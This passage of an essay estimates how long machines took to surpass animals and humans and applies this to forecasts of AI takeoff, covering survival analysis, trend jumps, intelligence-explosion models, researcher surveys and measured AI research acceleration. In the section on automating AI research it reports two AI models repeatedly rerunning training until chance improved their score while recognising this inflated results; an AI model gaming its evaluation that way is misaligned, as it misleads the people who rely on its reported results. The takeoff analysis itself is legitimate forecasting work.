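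The choice of measure barely changes the median interval, but only because most kinds of machine have a single row. For aeroplanes alone, the interval ranges from 7 years to more than 122, depending on the measure.

### Cases that machines have not won

A list of famous successes leaves out the longest intervals. People remember the aeroplane and the steam engine because these machines surpassed animals, and they rarely cite a machine that still can't match an animal after a century of engineering.

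Counting only finished cases also makes recent technologies look quicker than they are. A machine that first worked in 1998 can be included in 2026 only if it surpassed biology within 28 years, whereas Pascal's calculator could have taken three centuries and still be included. The finished cases would therefore make it look as if machines were overtaking biology faster than before, even if they were not.

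Six unfinished cases help to correct this. Aeroplanes have not matched the swift's time aloft after 122 years, computers have probably not matched the brain's energy use per operation after 80 years, and legged robots have not matched the cheetah's speed after 53 years. StarCraft also counts as unfinished because programs had not clearly surpassed the best player after about 21 years, when Korzekwa's dates end.

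The other two are dexterity and self-repair, which have no agreed measure. Robot arms have worked in factories since 1961, but 65 years later no robot hand clearly matches a person's across everyday tasks. In 2001 engineers in Illinois made a plastic that could seal its own cracks with a liquid stored in tiny capsules, but after 25 years no machine heals as well as an animal does.

Leaving these cases out would bias the result, and so would pretending that they finished today. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids both errors. Each case counts for as long as we have watched it and then drops out. Let *n* be the number of cases that have lasted at least *t* years without an overtaking, and *d* the number in which machines overtake at *t*. The share of cases still not overtaken after *t* years is the product of

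1 − d/n

over every overtaking up to that time.

At 7 years, one of the 21 cases finishes, so the share falls to 20/21, or 0.95. Three more have finished by 17 years, which leaves 17 cases and a share of 0.81. StarCraft drops out at 21 years, which doesn't lower the share but leaves only 16 cases for the next step. When aeroplanes pass the vulture at 24 years, the share becomes 0.81 × 15/16, or 0.76. Later shares are calculated the same way.

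| Years | Cases remaining (*n*) | Overtakings (*d*) | Share not yet overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 20 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 19 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 17 | 18 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 16 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 14 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 46 | 12 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 49 | 11 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 53 | 9 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 62 | 7 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 63 | 6 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 117 | 3 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 302 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The share first drops below one half at 49 years, so the median is only three years longer than before. The proportion of intervals longer than a century changes much more, from 13% among the finished cases alone to an estimated 31% with the unfinished ones included.

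The time machines took to reach ten times the benchmark is more sensitive to the choice of cases. Ten of the measures in the table of cases allow ratios, and machines have reached ten times the benchmark on six of them, with a median of 48 years. Including the other four raises the median to 73 years. Hardly any case is near either figure. Calculators and computers took two or three years and everything else took at least 36, so the median depends mostly on how many vehicles and how many computers are on the list.

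The method assumes that an unfinished case is no different from a finished one that had lasted as long. That is doubtful for time aloft, since few people have needed an aeroplane that stays up for ten months. The choice of unfinished cases is also arbitrary. Animals do hundreds of things better than any machine, and adding ten of these, each unfinished after 120 years, would push the median past 120 years. Nobody has a complete list of contests between machines and biology from which to draw a fair sample.

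### Cases that share parts

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a Kaplan-Meier estimate gives a 95% interval of 43 to 117 years for the median. This interval is already wide, and it assumes the 21 cases are independent.

They are far from independent. Record cars used aircraft engines, aeroplanes used engines first designed for boats, and chess, draughts and Go programs all improved as computers did. Apart from self-repair, the cases form two families: eight depend mainly on engines and twelve on electronics. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *N* cases come in families of *m*, and any two in the same family have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry as much information as

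N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 20 cases in families of about ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/5.5, or fewer than four. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But a fifth record for aeroplanes, or a fourth board game, would add little.

### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is more systematic but addresses a different question. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridges to superconductors, to find out how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its past trend. The project studied these leaps because AI might make one too.

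They measured each jump in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. In general,

jump = (new record − old record) / yearly progress − years since the old record.

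Subtracting the elapsed years means that a technology that stalls for a century and then catches up with its old trend has not jumped.

Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate in a single jump and, in the researchers' judgment, clearly broke from a well-established trend. One was the first nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of some 7,000 years. The other events included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop transatlantic flight.

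Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit on how common they are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. Jumps may also be easier to find in measures that matter less. Sixteen trends concerned features of products, such as the size of ships, and contained 32 jumps of over a century, counting unclear ones. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and contained none, though six is a small number.

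AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump that equalled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. In March 1956, the Fairey Delta 2 raised the official record from 1,323 to 1,822 km/h. The record had been rising by about 26 km/h a year, so the gain of 499 km/h equalled about 19 years of progress, after subtracting the seven months since the previous record.

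This assumes that the earlier trend was a straight line. If speed had instead been growing by a steady percentage since the first official record of 1906, the rate was about 7% a year, and the same flight was only

ln(1,822/1,323) / 0.071 − 0.6 ≈ 4 years

ahead of the trend. It would not count as a jump at all. For cars, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump of more than ten years along a single straight line. Dividing the same records into several straight lines produces four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

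The right trend can also depend on the question, as the transatlantic flight of 1919 shows. According to *description vs simulated prediction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, steamship speeds looked exponential at the time but linear in hindsight. On the linear trend, steamships might have taken 500 years to become as fast as the plane. But a forecaster of the day would have used the exponential trend, so the estimate of how wrong they would have been is much smaller.

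That flight was a jump in the speed of ocean crossings, although aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. They had been faster than ships for years but could not carry enough fuel to cross the ocean. Once they could, crossings benefited immediately from all the speed aeroplanes had gained since 1903. AI's performance could jump in the same way at a job that needs several skills, if AI is already far better than people at most of them and then becomes good enough at the last.

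Machines can overtake biology without a jump, because a trend that keeps rising will eventually pass any fixed benchmark. Chess programs passed the best human's rating in 2006, and their ratings showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. A jump also doesn't guarantee overtaking. Balloons made apparent jumps of over a thousand years' progress in altitude in 1784 and 1803, but the higher of the two flights reached only 7,280 metres, well below the vulture.

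AI could go far beyond human level very quickly without producing what AI Impacts would count as a jump, because AI Impacts measures jumps against the earlier rate of progress. Record-setting cars have improved by 2.4% a year since 1899, so ten years of progress is a 27% improvement. METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, so a new model could have ten times the horizon of the last and be only a year ahead of the trend.

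### Steady rates, and faster ones for newer technologies

Instead of looking for breaks in trends, Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, looked for what stayed the same. He was a professor of mechanical engineering, and he supposed that engineers come to expect a certain improvement during a career of about 30 years. If a technology becomes *n* times as good in that time, its quality after *t* years is

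Q = Q₀ × n^(t/30)

where *Q₀* is the quality at the start. A tenfold improvement then takes 30 × ln(10)/ln(*n*) years. He estimated *n* for 14 technologies, including these:

| Technology | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 times | 104 years |
| Steam power, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 times | 75 years |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 times | 112 years |
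| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 times | 30 years |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807 times | 10 years |
| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 10^12 times | 2.5 years |

These figures are close to the times machines took to improve tenfold after overtaking the best animals or humans: 98 years for cars, 36.5 for aeroplanes and 3 for supercomputers. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lienhard used some of the same records.

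He concluded that each technology improves at a constant rate once serious work on it has begun, and that technologies that began after about 1832 improve faster the later they began. If the first conclusion is right, a machine's rate of improvement before it overtakes biology is a good guide to its rate afterward.

But Lienhard's definitions help keep the rates steady. He called a technology complete when it approached a physical limit, as he did with steam power after 1850, and left out the slower years. When a new design changed the character of a device, he called it a replacement and started a new line, so aircraft don't affect his trend for land transport, nor electric clocks his trend for mechanical ones. Someone forecasting AI can't leave out the years when it slows down, or know in advance when something will replace it.

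The 38 trends are also less steady than Lienhard's 14. Fifteen of them had a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. However, Lienhard's land transport data form a single trend of about 2% a year, from steam carriages through trains to jet cars. This supports the earlier point that the rapid progress from Benz to Jenatzy was a new kind of vehicle catching up with an old trend.

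His second conclusion makes a prediction that we can check against later machines. Before 1832, a technology took about 40 years to improve by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). For one that began in a later year *Y*, his fitted curve gives roughly

40 × e^(−(Y − 1832)/36) years.

For a technology that began in 1979, when he published, this is eight months. For one that began in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, the curve implies a tenfold improvement every seven or eight months, which is not far from the growth rate of METR's time horizons. But if AI began in 1957, with the first complete chess program, a tenfold improvement takes nearly three years.

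Humanoid robots fit the curve much worse. The first one walked in 1973, so the curve predicts a tenfold improvement in less than two years. Their running speed rose from ASIMO's 3 km/h in 2004 to the 46 km/h that Unitree reports in 2026, or tenfold about every 18 years. Lienhard's fastest cases were mostly electronics and laboratory instruments, so his curve may reflect engineers starting to work on electronics in the twentieth century rather than all new technology improving faster.

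### Records in machine learning

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) studies AI directly, using 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning tests up to November 2021. It also studies speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because speedrunning's record histories are longer and more reliable.

Error rates can't fall below zero, so Erdil and Sevilla converted each error rate *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, cutting errors from 20% to 10% is an improvement of 0.81. They found that successive improvements on a test tend to shrink, with the size of the *k*th roughly proportional to

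k^(−0.57)

so that the tenth is typically about a quarter as large as the first. As a check, they left out the last improvement on each of 254 tests and predicted it from the earlier ones. The average error was 11%, compared with 17% for a forecast of no change.

Progress can continue even as improvements shrink. If the exponent were below −1, the total improvement would approach a fixed limit. At −0.57 the total grows without limit, which suggests that the tests were still far from any ceiling. In speedrunning the exponent is about −0.93, much closer to the point where records would level off.

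Erdil and Sevilla's model implies that about one improvement in 50 is ten times as large as recent ones. No test in the data had more than 13 improvements, so someone following one test would probably never see such a leap. We should expect about 30 such leaps among all 1,552 improvements. A forecaster who remembers the most striking results in the whole field will therefore overestimate the chance of a leap on any particular test.

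The model counts improvements rather than years. If researchers set records twice as often, the improvements would shrink as before but AI would progress faster, so the results can't give a crossing time. The data also end a year before the first widely used chatbots.

### From past cases to a forecast for AI

A forecast for AI from any of these samples depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that one thing belongs to many classes, and each can give a different answer. AI is a machine that overtakes living things, a product of electronics, a game player and a piece of software, and these classes give very different intervals.

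| Reference class | Interval | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 cases | Overtaking time | 7 to 302 years, median 49 |
| Seven human skills, including StarCraft | Crossing time | 1 to 49 years, median 21 |
| Skills that AI or robots began to cross since 2012 | Crossing time | 1 to 5 years |
| Vehicles and engines | Tenfold time | 36 to over 175 years |
| Calculating machines and computers | Tenfold time | under 2 to 3 years |

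Overtaking times are the largest class of intervals but the least useful, because they end where a takeoff begins. They would still help if machines that overtook biology quickly also tended to reach ten times the benchmark quickly. Six cases in the table have both intervals, and the rank correlation between the two is −0.43, where +1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Cars passed the cheetah quickly but were slow to reach ten times its speed, while calculators did the opposite. Six cases are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, but they don't suggest that a short overtaking time predicts a short tenfold time.

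The crossing times are more relevant to the question about AI, but they are also a selected group. The seven skills all have a rating, a time or a score. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that on some tasks programs and people differ in kind rather than in amount, so nobody can time a crossing. The recent crossings are also the ones that finished quickly. They would not include a skill where AI entered the human range in 2015 and is still far from the top.

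Any of these classes would be a better guide to AI if its members had improved for the same reasons AI does. Cars needed about a thousand times the power to go ten times as fast, but there is no known reason for AI to follow the same cube law. Computers are a more natural comparison because AI runs on them, but a computer ten times as fast does not make an AI ten times as capable. AI can also increasingly do the work of improving itself, which cars and calculators could not.

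*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises a different objection. It accepts that a steady line on a graph often continues for another year or two, but argues that it is hard to know what height of the line corresponds to an important event in the world. If METR's trend continues for a year, the best public models will have time horizons of about 270 hours, but nobody knows whether such a model would be far beyond human level.

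The cases also can't rule out an extremely fast takeoff. None of the seven skills is known to have taken only days to cross. Suppose they were a fair and independent sample, and that each new skill had a probability *q* of being crossed that fast. The chance of seeing no such crossing in seven skills is (1 − *q*)^7, which is 5% when *q* is 0.35. So even on these generous assumptions, the record is compatible with a probability as high as about one in three.

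A forecaster could defend a crossing time of one to five years for a single skill if a computer can check the answers, because that was true of the recent crossings in mathematics. For a skill that depends on judgement, the range should extend to several decades, as it did for chess and draughts. AI as a whole has no earlier case to count, so a forecaster who bases a forecast on the fast classes rather than the slow ones has to justify that choice by explaining what drives AI progress.

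## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

Engineers designed each new aeroplane, and they did not become any cleverer when aeroplanes surpassed swifts. AI programs now write much of the code for their successors, which is the main reason not to rely on the earlier intervals. At one leading company, AI already seems to have roughly doubled the pace of improvement. Nobody knows whether that gain will compound, and forecasts of the time from human level to far beyond it range from months to decades.

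### From Good's argument to a number of years

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

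Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished AI as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than anyone, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He expected each to follow the one before within decades, unless a war or a decision to stop prevented it. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable, but chose decades to be conservative. We can't tell from Good's argument which is right, because a chain of machines that each design a better one could take a week or a thousand years.

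Chalmers also described a numerical version, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work and the designers are AIs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. All the doublings together take four years, after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

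*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) focuses on the practical advantages a human-level AI would have as a researcher, such as being easy to copy and edit. Copying probably matters most for timing, since raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years and copying a program takes perhaps a few minutes. These advantages are good reasons to expect a faster takeoff than the history of cars would suggest, but they don't determine how long it would take.

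### A model with shrinking or growing doubling times

Suppose that AI software doubles in efficiency in six months, meaning that it does the same work with half the computing. Each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

6 × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q) months.

If *q* is 0.8, the doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30 months, however many there are. If *q* is 1.2, they take 6, 7.2, 8.64 months and so on, and the tenth doubling alone takes 31 months.

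| Gain in efficiency | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16 months | 20 months | 25 months |
| 1,000 times | 27 months | 5 years | 13 years |
| 1 million times | 30 months | 10 years | 92 years |

The time to a tenfold gain depends mostly on how long the first doubling takes and hardly at all on *q*, so somebody who wants to know only when AI will be ten times as efficient can largely ignore the debate about explosions. For a millionfold gain, the time depends almost entirely on *q*. It would also be hard to tell early on which column applied, because after three doublings the fast case is only seven months ahead of the slow one.

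No real technology can double forever, and software ten times as efficient isn't necessarily ten times as capable. The model is useful mainly because it reduces a vague disagreement to one number.

### What sets the ratio

Let *d* be how many times as much research each doubling needs as the last one did, and let *g* be how many times as fast research goes after each doubling. Then

q = d / g.

Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and that they do twice as much research. Then *g* is 2. Doublings speed up if each needs less than twice as much research as the last (*d* < 2), and slow down if each needs more. The table's fast case has *d* = 1.6 and its slow case has *d* = 2.4.

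Research does get harder in most fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. The transistor count doubled about 21 times in that period, so *d* was about 1.15. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and progress stayed roughly steady, which suggests that feedback doesn't always lead to an explosion. But people still did most of the research, and their number grew just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Had research effort doubled each time the transistor count did, *q* would have been 1.15/2, or about 0.6.

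AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't give a company more chips. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips produces only 41% more research. With *d* at 1.6, *q* is then 1.6/1.41, or 1.13, and the fast case becomes a slow one. More efficient software counteracts this by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but it helps less if ideas have to be tested at the scale of the newest models before anyone can trust them.

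Work that people still do has a similar effect. If people do a fraction *h* of the research at their old pace, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as people did, the whole goes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. Let *h* be 10%. When AI goes from eight times human speed to sixteen, research goes from 4.7 times its old pace to 6.4 times, so *g* is only 1.36. However fast the AI becomes, research never exceeds ten times its old pace until AI takes over some of that last tenth. Epoch AI has drawn up a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Repeating those ratings every few months would show whether *h* is shrinking.

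AI could also relieve the shortage of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production respectively. If a lack of computing power stalls the software loop, the other two could restart it, though probably more slowly, because building factories takes time.

### Estimates of the length of takeoff

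Several groups have replaced such made-up numbers with estimates. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used effective compute, the computing used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. In his model, AI can do a larger share of cognitive work as effective compute grows. His best guess was that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of this work as to do 20% of it. Companies close that gap by spending more and by improving chips and algorithms. AI speeds up these improvements as it takes over research tasks.

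In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start later, when AI can do all AI research, and hold the number of chips fixed. They run their model many times, varying three inputs. The first is how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, which ranges from 2 to 32 times. The second is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten. The third, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when total past research doubles, and it ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. With *g* at 2, this corresponds to a *q* from 2.8 down to 0.6, with a central value of about 0.9. The evidence slightly favours shrinking doubling times but also allows for growing ones.

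The AI Futures Project updated its own model in 2026. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, thinks AI currently makes coding twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. He places the Automated Coder at a speed-up of 20 times. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

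5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months.

If the present speed-up were only 1.04 times, which he treats as something like a lower bound, it would take 44 months.

That calculation covers only the time until the first milestone. The update also made the takeoff after it somewhat slower, because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. One set a maximum on the time from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing chips. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would stretch this stage to at least six months. Much of the uncertainty about takeoff therefore comes from judgements made outside the model.

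The model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with only eight, whose median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. This simpler model doesn't assume that AI becomes better than people at choosing which experiments to run, but most of its simulations still end in enormous gains within a few years.

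| Forecast | From | To | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI can do 20% of cognitive work | AI can do all of it | 50% chance of under 3 years, 25% of under 1 year, 20% of over 10 years |
| Davidson (2023) | AI can do all cognitive work | Superintelligence | probably under a year |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI does all AI research | 3 years of progress at recent rates | 60% chance of under a year |
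| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI does all AI research | 10 years of progress at recent rates | 20% chance of under a year |
| *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | about 9 months |
| METR (2026) | AI does 99% of AI research | AI 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient | 2 to 3 years |

The rows start and finish at different points, so their estimates aren't directly comparable. The starting point of Davidson's 20% row may already have passed, in which case a ten-year takeoff would be well under way. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have so far moved at 70% to 90% of the speed of its scenario.

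These forecasts rely on trends within AI, such as spending on chips, the efficiency of algorithms, time horizons and, in the AI Futures Project's case, the leading company's revenue. None uses data from aeroplanes, engines or chess programs. This avoids the need to choose a reference class, but a rate measured over a few years of fast progress may not last, just as the rapid rise in aircraft speeds before 1913 did not.

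### What researchers expected when asked

A few surveys have asked AI researchers how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) defined human-level AI as AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked people to assume that such AI will exist, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after that. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

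The survey went to 549 people, and 170 replied. Only 26 of the 250 members of a Greek association for AI did so. The largest group of respondents came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, and they had presumably chosen the subject because they thought it promising. The medians were lower, at 5% and 50%, among the 29 who replied out of the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

AI Impacts put a similar question to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 of them replied (21% of those invited), and in 2022, 738 replied (17%).

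| Survey | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

The AI Impacts question starts from a much higher level. Its human-level AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so it has already passed the best person at everything. The remaining distance to "vastly better than humans at all professions" should therefore be shorter than the distance Müller and Bostrom asked about, and the probabilities should be higher. The AI Impacts respondents gave the same or lower probabilities. This may be because the two surveys had different respondents, but the respondents may also have paid little attention to where the interval began.

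Better evidence shows that wording affects the answers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* repeats the best-known result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of almost 3,000 researchers, a 50% chance by 2047 that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people. That date came from a question about tasks. When the survey asked other respondents about occupations, the date was 2116. Since asking nearly the same thing in two ways produced dates 69 years apart, there is little reason to trust an answer about what would happen within two years of AI reaching that level.

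The respondents were also poor at forecasting progress in their own field. In 2016 they expected AI to need more than thirty years to match the best contestants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Nine years later, AI reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and in 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This suggests they were too cautious about AI capability in general, though they could have expected human-level AI too late and still be right about how long the next stage takes.

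AI Impacts also asked respondents about the feedback argument, which says that AI doing nearly all research could, in under five years, make technological progress more than ten times as fast. In 2022, about half gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. That is hard to reconcile with a 10% chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years, unless respondents thought that most of the acceleration would come in the later years or that it would take a long time to make machines more capable.

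### How much AI research AI now does

The best current measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

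Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

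A doubled pace could be the first step of a feedback loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But we can't tell from one change of pace whether the next will be larger or smaller, just as we couldn't determine *q* from a single doubling time. Part of the change may have been a one-time boost from people's ideas. Epoch AI traced the recent acceleration on three of its measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers developed that method, and METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

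Measures taken closer to the work give very different figures. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Some of his colleagues disagree. The drop from eight to two is about what the formula for leftover human work predicts. If coding had taken up 57% of the work and became eight times as fast while nothing else changed, research as a whole would go twice as fast.

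People's own estimates of the speed-up are less reliable. In surveys that the AI Futures Project cites, Anthropic's employees put their coding speed-up at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times the following spring. The earlier figure is a median from heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a different kind of average, so the two are not strictly comparable. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the measurement a year later, so many programmers refused to do any tasks without AI that METR (2026) could conclude only that the speed-up had probably grown, with very weak evidence for how much.

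Writing code faster is still far from deciding what code to write. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could make a discovery of its own. They picked a recent training method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then gave two AI models that had never seen the paper describing it 3,000 hours of processor time each, and asked them to find a new method that beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

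Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning identified that this would inflate the results. A company that used such models as researchers would have to pay people to check everything, and this kind of leftover human work holds down *g*. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of its results. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying out known ones.

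AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. The researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors judged the resulting research and rejected both pieces. Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. Even so, both tests show that AI has taken over most of the engineering, while people still have to judge which results are worth having.

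It is harder to say whether a shortage of chips would hold back AI researchers. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This favours the software loop, because AI researchers could produce better algorithms without waiting for new chips. Yet Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both statements can be true if people found the better algorithms by running a great many experiments. In that case, *g* would be well below 2, even for a company with excellent AI researchers.

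Kaplan was responding to a proposal that companies stop at agreed limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Chalmers had listed a similar decision not to proceed among the things that could prevent an explosion. The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves out such decisions and forecasts what would happen if everyone went as fast as the technology allows. A takeoff could therefore last much longer than any of these models predict, even if they are all right about the technology.

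### Slow experiments and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any of this will transform the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish progress in AI methods from the products built on them and from the spread of those products through society, which happens only as fast as people and organisations change. They compare AI to electricity. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but factories gained little for about forty years. At first, owners simply replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

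The history of the machines in earlier sections fits this view. Hardly anyone owned a car when Jenatzy drove faster than a cheetah can run in 1899, and farmers were still ploughing with horses decades later. Japanese shops and banks kept using abacuses long after ENIAC was built.

But those examples also suggest that capability and adoption advance at different rates. Every interval collected here measures capability, regardless of how many people use the machine. Slow adoption would not have changed the date of Jenatzy's record. Adoption is the better guide to the risk of unemployment, and capability is the better guide to the risk that a single very capable system could do great harm.

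The feedback loop requires only a few AI companies to use AI in their own research, and their staff have strong reasons to do so. The programmers who would not work without AI are a sign of how quickly this has happened.

Some employers may be holding off on AI because it can't yet do the work, rather than because they are slow to change. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores of any model on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about test scores, but it also means that adoption could speed up sharply once the models are good enough.

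The need for experiments is a better argument for a slow takeoff than slow adoption is, because it can limit capability itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world and waiting to see what happens, as developers of self-driving cars had to do for years. This slows AI research less than it slows medicine, engineering and most other fields, because AI experiments run on computers and finish in hours or weeks. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever its designers are, although better designers might need fewer trials or learn more from each. AI could therefore go from human level to far beyond it quite quickly at writing software and designing algorithms, but much more slowly at curing diseases or building aeroplanes.
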